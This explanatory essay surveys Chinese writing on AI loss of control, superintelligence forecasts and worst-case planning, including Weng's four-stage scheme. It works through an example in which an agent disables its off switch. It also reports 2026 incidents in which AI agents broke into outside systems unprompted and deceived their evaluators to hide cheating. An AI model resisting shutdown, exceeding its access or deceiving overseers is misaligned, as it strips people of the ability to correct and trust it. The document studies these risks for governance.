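- Human-written text may run out, and errors can build up when a model trains on text that models have produced.
- Larger systems need more chips and electricity, and the income from AI may not grow fast enough to pay for them.
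- Experiments take time. A chemical reaction or an economic cycle does not speed up because the computer studying it has.
- A highly visible accident could lead regulators to license computing power.

A further obstacle is that today's models learn from text built on concepts that people have already formed. They did not work out ideas such as mass or causation from raw sensor readings. Yang Yanqing warns that high test scores may therefore reflect skill at filling gaps inside existing knowledge, and that a superintelligence would have to do experiments in the physical world. This version of the sceptic's argument could be tested, and it is better because it doesn't involve consciousness.

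The Chinese writers disagree about the singularity. Wang rejects it as bad science and the 2024 paper rejects it as bad philosophy, while *奇点降临* described it as almost here. Yang Yanqing accepts the proposed mechanism but doubts that the change would be sudden, which seems the most defensible of the four positions.

### Dates and forecasts

No forecast by a scholar of the school has turned up. The other texts contain few dates, and most of those are American.

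| Written | Text | Date given | Whose it is | What kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Wang | Within 30 years of 1993 | Vernor Vinge | A forecast that Wang repeats critically |
| 2016 | *奇点降临* | Already near or past | The article's own | A claim about the present |
| 2016 | *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* | None | The article's own | A condition: not before machines use quantum mechanics |
| July 2026 | Zhong | By 2030 | Elon Musk | A forecast that Zhong repeats |
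| August 2026 | Yang Yanqing | None for superintelligence | Yang Yanqing's own | An expectation of gradual change |

Vinge, a science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the technology for superhuman AI within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, when the best systems were chatbots of the ChatGPT generation. Kurzweil gave 2045 as his date in a 2005 book that sold well in Chinese translation. Estimates then circulating in China for how long it would take to go from strong AI to superintelligence ranged from two to thirty years, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

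Zhong reports Musk's forecast that AI *may* surpass human intelligence in every respect by 2030, calling it bold but not adopting it. If another article from the school gives "2030" or "2045" without separate reasons, it is most likely repeating Musk's or Kurzweil's forecast. A dozen Chinese articles repeating the same figure would still amount to one forecast.

Some of these claims are conditional but easy to mistake for predictions. *奇点降临* describes runaway growth once a program can produce a stronger one. Zhong also repeats Musk's warning that AI may escape control once somebody achieves human-level AI. Yang Yanqing imagines millions of copies when a single model reaches the human median. A writer can believe all of these claims and still think the conditions won't be met for a century.

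Yang Yanqing writes that the supply of human text will probably run out at the end of this century's "10s" (10年代). This is presumably a slip for the 2020s, since the article was written in August 2026.

### A state think tank's ranking of the risk

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry that plays a central part in setting China's AI standards, released a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. The report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology involved is, according to Issue 24 of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

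CAICT gives high priority to severe harms that are likely and already visible in current systems. It gives medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which are common but not very serious. It ranks self-awareness and loss of control in AGI lower, at "medium-low", because it thinks the harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. Only risks such as experimental applications and threats of very limited scope rank below that. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for AGI, so its advice is less dismissive than the label suggests.

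The ranking is reasonable for deciding what a regulator should do this year, because a technical standard is difficult to write for a system that nobody has built. It is much weaker as a judgement of how much the risk matters. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen and does one unit of harm, while losing control of an AGI has one chance in ten thousand of happening and would do a million units. The expected harm is 1 from the leak and 100 from the AGI. To put the leak first given these harms, CAICT would need to think the chance of losing control was smaller than one in a million, or have some reason for not multiplying severity by likelihood. The newsletter's account includes no such estimate or reason.

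CAICT also puts self-awareness and loss of control in the same category. If Zhong is right that a machine could escape control without being aware of anything, grouping them makes loss of control look more remote than it is. The report's example of developing self-awareness is AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is unconvincing, because two programs might switch to a compact code to save time.

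The evidence is also a problem. CAICT observes that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. A country that seldom tests for early signs of a danger will record few of them, and the danger may look unlikely partly because of that.

Other Chinese experts were more worried in the same month. A report from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and risks "even" to human survival. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the report with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that Beijing is racing towards AGI, and about forty experts contributed. Zeng later discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator, and China Daily's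 *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts that February under the heading "Better slow than sorry". So the Party's main newspaper was willing to discuss the subject, although according to the newsletter, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. Neither CAICT nor the committee is reported to have predicted a year for superintelligence.

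### The claimed limits and the results of 2026

Reports from 2026 cast doubt on some of the limits that these writers describe. In 2016 *奇点降临* reported a general belief that AI would beat people only where goals and rules were clear, and would be helpless where people rely on intuition. In September 2026 Guancha described today's systems as able to write difficult programs and disprove mathematical conjectures. Mathematics has clear rules, but they don't show where to look for a disproof, and mathematicians usually attribute that part to intuition. Such results also partly weaken Yang Yanqing's suspicion that models only fill gaps in existing knowledge. But a conjecture is already stated in human concepts, and Yang's harder test is whether a machine can work out an idea like mass or causation from raw sensor readings. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that none of seven leading models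 could get past real cyber defences in PACEbench, a test by Chinese researchers. By July 2026 two OpenAI models had exploited security flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, the incident with which Zhong begins. The two results are not directly comparable, since OpenAI's researchers had loosened the models' safety limits and the defences were different, but the second was an attack on a real company's working system.

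## What loss of control means in these texts

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), joins "lose" and "control" without specifying who has lost control of what. Newspapers use it for runaway cars, crowds and prices as well as for AI. Its usual opposite in official writing, 可控 ("controllable"), is just as elastic. Writers on AI can mean at least four different things by these words:

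- A system escapes the people who run it.
- People hand a judgement over to a machine and find that they can't take it back.
- The technology changes faster than regulators can write rules for it.
- A country depends on foreign chips and software that somebody else can withhold.

An official told to keep AI "controllable" could reasonably test whether a model shuts down on command, keep trained staff in an office that uses AI, draft a regulation, or pay for a chip factory. Each of these addresses a different problem and would do little about the other three.

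### The school's own use of the words

Three searches for writing by the school's scholars on losing control of AI found only the paper by Weng, the doctoral student, but they did not reach the pages of *Study Times* itself. Only the title has turned up for He Zhe's 2016 article in *Administration Reform* on how government should adapt to the age of AI. Not even abstracts have turned up for two later articles that He Zhe may have written, on human security in the AI age (2018) and on AI's social risks (2020). He Zhe's views on loss of control therefore remain unknown.

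Weng's abstract does not contain 失控 and contains 可控 only once, in the phrase 常态可控, roughly "controllable as a normal condition". Weng wants to keep the risk from AI controllable, which is different from keeping an AI system controllable. A government can hold down a risk by limiting where people may use a product, or by making companies pay for damage, even if nobody can predict what the product will do. Conversely, a gang can fully control a system that it uses for fraud.

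Of the four senses of loss of control, only the regulator's has turned up in the school's writing, and the evidence for it is a single phrase. When Weng compares AI to Chernobyl, the accidents in mind may include a machine escaping its operators, but the abstract doesn't mention one.

The abstract gives parts of a causal chain but doesn't specify what fails first. People struggle to deal with the failure because algorithms, data flows and human-machine interaction are opaque, which creates what Weng calls a "cognitive predicament" (认知困境) and makes it hard to assign responsibility afterwards. The harm then passes to later generations as energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social ties. The middle step is weak because opacity explains why people might notice a fault late, or never find out who caused it, but not why they couldn't switch the system off once they had noticed.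 That inability is what separates a loss of control from an ordinary accident.

### The Tsinghua glossary

The most careful Chinese treatment of 失控 (loss of control) is an entry by Li Qiang (2025), who directs a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. The entry appears in *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）*, part of a glossary of AI risk terms from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Li Qiang found no definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese literature. Chinese writers normally treat the term as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control requires.

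For Li Qiang, control means mastering something and keeping it within bounds. It also requires assessing it clearly and accurately, and being able to correct the process. By this definition, people can lose control of a system if they no longer know what it is doing, even if they can still switch it off.

Li Qiang then distinguishes two dimensions of 失控. In one, the thing itself stops working according to set rules or human wishes. In the other, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Under the entry's own definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not pursue the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and step in. Because either condition is enough, the definition is very broad, as four invented cases show.

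| | People can step in | People cannot step in |
|---|---|---|
| **The system does what people intended** | An ordinary translation program | A faultless power-grid controller that nobody can override |
| **The system departs from what people intended** | A chatbot that gives wrong answers until its owner takes it offline | An agent that carries on after its operators try to stop it |

Only the translation program is under control by this definition. Counting the power-grid controller as a loss of control seems right, because people should worry about an override before they need it. Counting the chatbot is more doubtful. Systems depart from their owners' intentions every day, and if each such fault is a 失控, a Chinese report that a company's AI went "out of control" may describe what an English-speaking engineer would call a bug. A diagram at the end of the entry more sensibly presents control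 as a scale from absolute control to loss of control, with risk rising as control falls.

The entry also borrows two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li Qiang suggests putting "AI system" in place of the armed group. Suppose a company trains an agent and designs a test for it, and during the test the agent attacks a stranger's server. The company had overall control, since it trained the agent and planned the test, but not effective control, since nobody ordered the attack.

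Courts developed these tests to decide when a state is legally responsible for what others did. They work well for assigning blame but much less well for establishing whether anyone could have stopped the act. The company in the example could have overall control in law while none of its engineers knew what the agent was doing. That result may be useful to a prosecutor, but it would be a serious mistake for a safety team to find it reassuring.

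### Suppliers, regulators and lost judgement

When Chinese writers worry about foreign suppliers, they generally use 可控 as part of 自主可控, "autonomously controllable". Yang Jianlei, in the Party periodical *Hongqi Wengao*, wants China to treat autonomous control of core technology as a bottom line. The underlying complaint is that China's supply of high-end training chips is still 受制于人, literally "subject to control by others", and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks for deep learning. "Controllable" here means free from foreign control, so a model trained entirely on Chinese chips could meet Yang's requirement and still ignore its operators.

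The regulator's sense is common in official commentary. Xinhuanet's article on the Shanghai speech quotes Xi's call for timely measures against loss of control alongside his call to judge precisely how far regulation should go. It then warns against neglecting risk once machines begin to "think autonomously" and algorithms become deeply involved in public decisions. The dangers it lists are biased algorithms, people seeing only information that suits them, and misuse of personal data, not a thinking machine escaping control. A regulator could address all three of these real problems without settling whether advanced AI would accept correction.

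Official texts also group loss of control with misuse. Dangjian.cn (2026), a website under the Party's propaganda department, quotes the Shanghai speech in *学习语*, a collection of Xi's remarks. In a single sentence, Xi asked for safeguards against abuse and malicious use and for AI to remain under human control. But an AI that obeys a fraudster is already under human control, and the remedy is to restrict access or punish the fraudster. Punishing the user won't help if nobody can direct the system.

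The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese bodies issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator, makes the same combination. Li Qiang quotes its passage on losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The concern is that models learn some of the underlying theory in training, extremists get it from them, and existing controls on such weapons then fail. In this scenario people lose control of the knowledge, even though the model may have followed its instructions perfectly.

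The gradual surrender of judgement gets the least attention. In Zhong's report of the Shanghai speech, Xi asked how safety can be guaranteed once algorithms take part in decisions, but neither Zhong nor Xinhuanet explains how people might lose the ability to decide. For example, a county office might let a model rank welfare applications. The results are good for five years, so the office stops training staff to assess cases, and the experienced ones retire. The model has never disobeyed anyone, and an official can turn it off at any time, but nobody would then be able to assess the applications. Li Qiang's definition would probably count this as loss of control, because effective intervention requires somebody who can recognise a bad decision and make a better one.

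Yang Jianlei expects nearly the reverse, that AI will take over routine work and free people to become "super individuals" who command the whole and make the complex decisions. That could happen, but this view leaves out that people often learn to make complex decisions by first handling many routine ones. This is arguably the most practical of the four problems for a school that trains officials, but unfortunately no article by its teachers on the subject has turned up.

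### Whether a machine needs a will to resist

The main technical argument about loss of control starts from an ordinary goal and does not assume that a machine wants freedom or power for its own sake. Whatever the goal is, a system will usually fail to reach it if someone switches the system off. If the system plans well enough to foresee this, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

The argument does not require an agent to feel fear or pride, or to want to survive, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task if nobody interrupts it, and it puts the chance of an interruption at 30%. If it leaves its off switch alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Suppose also that disabling the switch would rule out an interruption but distract the agent slightly, lowering its chance of success without interruption from 90% to 85%. An agent that picks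 the option most likely to succeed would disable the switch, and would do so whenever it thought an interruption more than about 6% likely.

The argument holds only if the agent knows about the switch, can reach it, and has no goal that outweighs finishing the task. A sceptic can dispute any of these conditions, and designers can work on all of them. In the example, a penalty worth more than 22 percentage points of success would make the agent leave the switch alone. But the penalty covers only the kinds of interference that the designers thought of, and a more capable agent is likely to find others. So the argument establishes a tendency that designers must counteract, but not how hard that will be.

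China's official framework puts more emphasis on the machine becoming self-aware. Li Qiang quotes the relevant scenario, whose heading refers to the awakening of "self-awareness" (自我意识). In it, AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and may end up competing with humanity for control. The framework's drafters seem to have included self-awareness because they felt a machine needs a motive for seeking power. In the technical argument, the motive is that resources, spare copies and power over the people who might interrupt it would help a system with almost any goal, so it could pursue all three without being self-aware.

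This matters in practice because a regulator who waits for signs of self-awareness may act too late. The framework's countermeasures are better than its scenario. They include regular tests by developers for potential loss of control and strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival, so that AI stays "always under human control". The framework used this phrase ten months before Xi did in his Shanghai speech, and applied it to a much graver danger than biased algorithms.

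Li Qiang also cites a 2025 white paper on the safety of AI agents, which gives a purely mechanical account of what it calls behavioural loss of control. An agent leaves its intended path, with unpredictable physical consequences, because its formal objective doesn't match what its designers wanted, its management of resources fails, or its behaviour drifts as it evolves. This explains what fails, but again not why people can't correct it. Li Qiang's own definition improves on its reference framework by dropping self-awareness.

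Zhong comes closer to the technical argument than any of these. In Zhong's paperclip story, the machine removes the obstacles to its task. Zhong also makes the good point that a system can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined, so checking that each instruction is safe isn't enough. Someone who approves each step separately could still miss where the steps lead. Zhong doesn't mention that the people supervising the system may themselves be one of the obstacles, and goes straight to the need for sensible goals, permissions and boundaries. Those are worthwhile precautions, but they don't deal with a system that has reasons to get around them.

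Zeng Yi, who led the World Internet Conference report on loss of control and is now a professor at Renmin University, describes a different mechanism. In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？*, a report by the state broadcaster CCTV News (2026), Zeng observes that people sometimes solve problems by unexpected and immoral means, and that AI learns from the many examples on the internet. Because nobody has calibrated its values well enough to rule such methods out, AI uses them without intending harm. Zeng calls this the real risk of AI.

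Zhong describes a machine that would find the harmful method by searching for whatever works, while Zeng describes one that has learned it from humans. The remedy depends on which cause matters more. Better training data and better values should help a great deal if the main cause is imitation. If it is search, a system trained only on the writings of virtuous people might still discover that deceiving its supervisor is an effective way to complete its task. Both causes could easily operate in the same system, and neither requires the system to have a will of its own.

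The idea that a machine might resist people strategically had appeared in Chinese by 2021, when the engineers Liu Yuqing and Gao Wen discussed Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Weng's abstract doesn't mention that idea or say that machines will acquire a will. An abstract is too short to show that Weng overlooked the question, but there is no evidence yet that anyone at the school has engaged with it.

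### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

Between June and September 2026, AI agents that American companies were training or testing repeatedly got into outside computer systems, including government ones, though no one had told them to. No response by a writer at the school has turned up. Weng's paper came out a year earlier, so it isn't a comment on these events, but they are real cases of the AI accidents Weng was concerned about.

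Commentators elsewhere in China responded quickly but disagreed about what had gone out of control. Zhong's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, dated 24 July, treats the machine's escape as the main problem. Zhong cites a growing body of opinion that loss of control is a risk that "really exists" (真实存在), which is slightly more cautious than asserting it directly. But the commentary opens by declaring that something people had long feared has finally happened, so Zhong almost certainly shares that opinion.

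Zhong takes the incident as proof that America's market-led policy is likely to lead to loss of control over AI. The inference is weak, because the agents in the July case were being tested for how dangerous they were, and a stricter regulator might well have required the same test. Stricter rules on how companies isolate such tests could have helped, but Zhong would need to identify the missing rule and show that Chinese laboratories have avoided similar trouble, not just left it unreported.

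In the *People's Daily* commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, Meng Fanzhe (2026) acknowledges that the models acted without instructions but attributes the failure to the government, whose ability to govern has fallen behind the technology. This diagnosis is compatible with one that finds the fault in the machine, but it leads to work on laws, standards and monitoring. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the models acted as they did.

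Meng also uses the July intrusion to argue for open models. Engineers at the company that was attacked wanted AI to help them analyse the intrusion, but safety guardrails prevented several closed models from helping, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own machines. From this Meng argues that openness makes AI safer, since risks are easier to find when more people can inspect the code. The example fairly shows that open models can help defenders. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or force their owners to install a correction, which counts heavily against openness when the concern is whether people can still stop a system. Inspection also helps less with a neural network than with ordinary software, because people can look at all of its numbers and still not know what it will do.

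By September some Chinese experts were discussing loss of control as something to investigate. On 21 September a United Nations scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which covered the risk of losing human control and used the July incident as its case. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre told CCTV News that calls for humans to keep control had become more specific that year because experts now had real cases of risks they used to explore through hypothetical scenarios. Liu Dian of Fudan University called the incident a jailbreak (越狱). CCTV's headline used a milder word, 越界 ("crossing a boundary"), which suggests trespassing more than escape.

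According to CCTV's account of the brief, the agents also deceived their evaluators and tried to hide that they had cheated. This matters more to the meaning of 失控 than the break-in does, because the deception was aimed at the people checking the agents. Under Li Qiang's definition, the July case is therefore a failure of supervision as well as of goals. It also looks much like what the technical argument predicts, a system that works against oversight while trying only to succeed in a test. One incident is not enough to show how often this will happen or whether better systems will do it more.

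The September case was milder in this respect. Hu Dingkun (2026) describes the company's response in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, an article for *Science and Technology Daily* on whether AI should slow down. By OpenAI's account, its monitors raised their highest alarm within 12 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the training run after two and a half hours. The agent had departed from its operators' intentions, but they could still stop it, so this case belongs with the faulty chatbot in the table, though the agent's abilities were much more alarming. OpenAI then paused training of its newest model. Australia's prime minister, however, said that OpenAI had waited until 10 September to notify the government of unauthorised access in June. Until then, the government could hardly have corrected a system that it didn't know had been inside its files.

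Hu distinguishes between the risk from current models and the risk from a later superintelligence, which most of the commentaries fail to do. The Americans who called for a slowdown that summer, including more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories, were mainly worried about superintelligence that might result from AI improving itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, yet considered the risk from current models low. On that view, the incidents are warnings about a later and much larger loss of control, in which no reviewer could end the run. Hu contrasts this with the views of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who denies that safety and speed conflict, and Andrew Ng, who thinks talk of extinction is closer to science fiction than to science. Hu concludes that neglecting safety and worrying about it too much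 both seem unwise, which gives officials little guidance.

By the end of the year, loss of control had become a routine item in lists of AI dangers. On 1 December, *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, an article by Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, on building a safe and controllable system of AI development. It names "system loss of control" (系统失控) alongside malicious misuse as a source of danger to public safety and ethics. Zhang Hongshi uses terms more precisely than most, listing controllable technology and effective regulation as separate aims, so achieving one doesn't count as achieving the other. For high-risk systems, the article calls for close monitoring, audit records and 人工兜底, a human backstop who steps in when the machine fails. These measures would have been enough for OpenAI's September case but not for a system that deceives the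 human backstop, and the article gives no plan for such a system.

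## Planning for a worst-case AI accident

Weng's paper, published in the journal *China Soft Science* in June 2025, tries to plan for a worst-case AI accident. A human backstop helps only if someone has planned for the AI to fail. Five searches found no other worst-case planning for AI from the school, but they again did not reach the pages of *Study Times*.

### Bottom-line thinking

Bottom-line thinking involves two separate jobs, preparing for the worst and setting limits. A town prepares for the worst by building its flood wall for the highest river level in a thousand years, and it sets a limit by refusing all building on the flood plain, whatever a developer offers.

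On 21 January 2019, six years before Weng's paper, Xi opened a seminar at the Central Party School for provincial and ministerial leaders on bottom-line thinking and major risks. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, he told them to guard against both "black swans" (very unlikely events) and "gray rhinos" (likely events that people neglect). He also asked for an early-warning system for risks in science and technology, and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving cars and other fields.

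*Study Times* soon printed a list of bottom lines by Xin Ming, whom CCAS, an Indian research centre, describes as a top Party theoretician. Under his list, nobody may challenge Party rule, breach environmental red lines or sacrifice core national interests, and China must avoid systemic financial risks and control key technologies. These limits are for politicians. Engineers who apply the principle to a machine have the much harder task of finding limits that an instrument can detect.

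The principle is attractive for AI policy mainly because it allows people to act before they agree. Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recommends it in *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology* (2024) as a way to stop endless discussion where there is no consensus. Liu had AI partly in mind, so Weng somewhat overstates the novelty of the approach when he writes that earlier AI research lacked such designs.

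### The Chernobyl comparison

Weng draws on the sociological idea that modernisation is "reflexive" (自反性), meaning that as it advances, it also produces the things that can stop it. His example is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Nuclear power was one of modernisation's great achievements, and so is AI. He concludes that the state should expect an extreme accident from AI too and design against it now. He uses Chernobyl as a metaphor and does not discuss what went wrong in the reactor.

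The paper gives two reasons why AI might produce such an accident. The first is "cognitive asymmetry". For example, a medical AI that has learned from millions of cases may treat a rare symptom as decisive, and the doctor cannot tell why. The second is that AI's decisions can be irreversible. A self-driving car may recognise a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to step in. Small errors then grow from one decision to the next, as when trading programs set off a market crash.

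Speed helps explain why people couldn't switch a system off in time to stop its first mistake. If the failure goes on for hours, something else must be keeping them from ending it.

The full paper, unlike its abstract, deals directly with machines that escape human control. In its worst case, values, science and technology, and social order all collapse after an AI breaks free. The paper cites Bostrom on the risk of an "intelligence explosion". So at least one person at the school has written about this danger, though he does not estimate how likely it is or when it might happen.

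### From two stages to four

Weng argues that governments usually manage risk in two stages. In the "process" stage, they watch a danger develop and decide whether to intervene. In the "result" stage, they choose measures to suit the harm they expect. They tend to start with fast, forceful measures, then use gentler ones to repair the damage the forceful ones did to people's rights.

He thinks this approach pays too little attention to who or what causes the danger, and wrongly treats the harm as the final stage. He therefore adds an "actor" stage at the beginning and a second "process" stage at the end, in which the harm affects later generations. The full chain is actor, process, result, process. The standards for its three links are transparency, prevention and blocking.

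Weng uses the word "actor" (主体) in two senses. In the criticism of existing policy, the neglected actors are organisations, such as biotechnology developers and network operators. In the new scheme, the actor is mostly the AI system itself, with its opaque algorithms. The difference matters for regulators because one that is good at inspecting companies could be very bad at inspecting models, or the reverse.

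**Transparency** covers algorithms, human-machine interaction and data flows. Independent auditors would use standard tools to trace each step of an AI's decisions, without making the company publish its source code. Weng compares the audits to a building code that requires fire lanes, because developers who expect an audit have to design for it. The AI would show users what it is doing and why, warn them about repeated abnormal commands, and let them report a misjudgement. Each piece of data would carry a digital identity from collection to destruction, so an auditor could trace a bad decision to bad data.

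**Prevention** covers safety thresholds, worst cases and redundancy. A safety threshold is the point in a system's development beyond which people can no longer control its risks. Weng wants developers to keep adjusting the threshold in response to the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. Developers would have to explain each change, show users the current safety level, and compensate users for losses if that level falls.

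For worst cases, he proposes monitoring the AI's underlying reasoning, building in an ethics check that it cannot bypass, and installing a physical cut-off that works independently of the software. Models that can write code, which now include nearly every leading language model, would count as high-risk and undergo a monthly "cognitive audit". Developers would be liable for life for extreme failures, and an extreme risk found in one region could trigger a worldwide freeze on certain functions of similar systems. Each point of risk would have at least three very different backups, and any important system would also have a simple offline version.

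**Blocking** covers energy use, "ethical debts" and social breakdown. Weng proposes rewarding AI for saving electricity during training, taxing wasteful systems, and holding developers responsible for energy costs that build up over generations. A new system would have to pay compensation for the ethical harm its predecessor did. To protect human work, he would reserve some tasks for people, make companies pay to retrain the workers they replace, and set what proportion of kindergarten teachers are human.

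Most of this third standard has little to do with accidents, since an AI that works perfectly still uses electricity and replaces workers. The closest parallel to radioactive waste is Weng's worry that a future "super AI" might decrypt and misuse biometric data, such as face scans, long after the company that collected it no longer exists.

The scheme also covers little of the hours and weeks after a failure. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases too: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Weng deals mainly with the first two, then moves almost directly from the accident to its effects on later generations.

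### An invented case: a regional power grid

Suppose an AI system runs the power grid of a Chinese province. It forecasts demand, sets the output of power stations, and opens and closes switches. On a hot evening, a faulty sensor reports an overload that doesn't exist, and the system starts cutting off districts to protect the line. The table applies Weng's proposals to this hypothetical case.

| | Before | During | After |
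|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Auditors trace how the system chooses which districts to cut off | The control room sees each cut and the reason for it, and staff can report a mistake | Auditors trace the false reading to the sensor |
| Prevention | The operator sets thresholds, installs a physical cut-off and tests three different backups | The cut-off disconnects the AI, and a basic offline version keeps water and power running | Any frozen functions in similar systems stay off until a safety review; developers answer for the failure |
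| Blocking | The operator studies the effect on jobs and reserves some work for human dispatchers | No specific measure | Developers remain liable for energy costs that build up over time |

The control-room display would probably explain the system's decision too late. If the system cuts off ten districts in two seconds, staff can read the explanation only afterwards, which is the problem of speed Weng describes.

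The physical cut-off is more useful, but it can't work quite like the relay he models it on, which trips a faulty circuit. A grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so disconnecting its controller is dangerous unless another one takes over at once. The offline version would need up-to-date information on which switches are open when it takes over, and somebody would have to maintain it for years without using it. The paper also misses a warning from Chernobyl, where a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button.

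The worldwide freeze has a good precedent in nuclear power, where people often say "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) traces much of the industry's regulation to lessons from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But switching off a safety-critical system also carries risk. Suppose twenty other provinces use the same AI, and freezing it gives each a 2% chance of a blackout that night. The freeze would then cause 0.4 blackouts on average, and would be justified only if leaving the AI on gave each province more than a 2% chance of a blackout. One broken sensor wouldn't justify the freeze, although a fault in the AI's design might.

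Weng makes such calculations difficult because he wants planners to treat extreme scenarios as certain, however improbable they are. That makes sense for designing a cut-off, which has to work whenever it is needed, but not for deciding how much to spend, because a planner who faces ten "certain" catastrophes has no way to rank them. CAICT takes nearly the opposite approach in its ranking of AI risks, placing a very severe danger lower if it is unlikely. Weng also wants to require a deposit for robots that can act physically, in proportion to the greatest damage they could do. If the rule covered the grid system, the deposit would have to reflect a province-wide blackout, and hardly any operator could pay it.

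Lifetime liability could also backfire, because it gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses as well as to build carefully. China Policy's *baseline thinking*, a 2020 briefing on how officials use the principle, notes that local officials run severe political risks when they depart from the line set by their superiors, and cites the early warnings about a new virus in Wuhan. An engineer who notices the bad sensor a month before the blackout should be able to report it safely, but Weng's paper includes no protection for doing so.

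### Who sets the thresholds

The paper names no body that would set the thresholds, though designers would adjust them and outsiders would review the adjustments. It also gives no unit, number or test for measuring them. The definition doesn't help much, because if a threshold is the point beyond which people lose control, they can only be sure where it is after they have crossed it.

Other proposals are easier to apply because they rely on things people can test. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which trigger extra safeguards, and "red lines", which can halt a model's development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain harmful biological agents. The framework specifies the tests developers should use to check for this, though someone still has to decide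 which score is too high. China's AI Safety and Development Association has also listed early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks among its aims, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

That decision is partly political. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI has no socially accepted risk tolerance like the one that guided safety limits for nuclear energy, and that the companies promoting AI have set weaker standards instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a better division of labour, the "safety case" used in aviation and medical devices. The regulator sets the maximum risk, and the developer must provide evidence that the product stays below it. Weng's scheme could easily adopt this approach, which would stop designers from changing their own limits.

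Weng calls his thresholds "breathing" (呼吸式) boundaries because a fixed limit may be too strict in one situation and useless in another. He has a point, but a limit that moves whenever conditions change isn't a bottom line. And if the AI's own readings help to set the limit, a faulty or deceptive system can loosen it. The grid operator could use both fixed and moving limits. It might never allow the system to cut power to a hospital, and during a heatwave it could lower the amount of electricity the system may redirect without approval.

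### Backups that fail together

Weng's advice on redundancy is probably the best part of the paper. He compares it to a climber carrying ropes of different materials, so that whatever breaks one may spare the others. Suppose the grid has three backups and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance of something that disables all three at once, the risk of total failure is at least 5%, fifty times as high.

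*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers the same problem in AI safety techniques. It argues for several layers of protection over a single very dependable one, because no technique is good enough alone, but the layers are less useful the more weaknesses they share. Weng asks for different technical designs, which helps, but he doesn't ask for different sources of information. Even excellent backups could all make the same mistake if they read the same broken sensor.

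### How far AI resembles a reactor

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists common objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and its future is uncertain. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn that people who group AI and nuclear technology together as "disruptive technologies" overlook differences in how they work and cause harm. AI is also harder to keep in one place than a reactor, because anyone with a model's files can copy it.

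Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can show what to avoid. Used this way, Weng's Chernobyl metaphor partly counts against his own scheme. According to *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), engineers learned from Chernobyl that adding safety devices to an inherently unsafe design is not enough, and the accident led to research on reactors that are safe by design. Most of Weng's strongest measures, including the audits, the cut-off and the offline version, are external devices. His built-in ethics check is closer to safe design, but he doesn't explain how to build one that an AI can't bypass.

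### Systems more capable than their overseers

The ethics check matters most if the AI is more capable than the people who supervise it. Weng intends his scheme to cover that case, since he tells planners to assume that an AI may keep getting worse after it crosses the threshold. But many of his measures depend on people understanding the machine. He accepts that doctors and medical AI can't fully follow each other's reasoning, yet expects auditors to trace every step of a decision. A very capable system could also display a convincing explanation that doesn't match its actual reasoning. Weng rightly wants to monitor the reasoning underneath the output, but doesn't say how.

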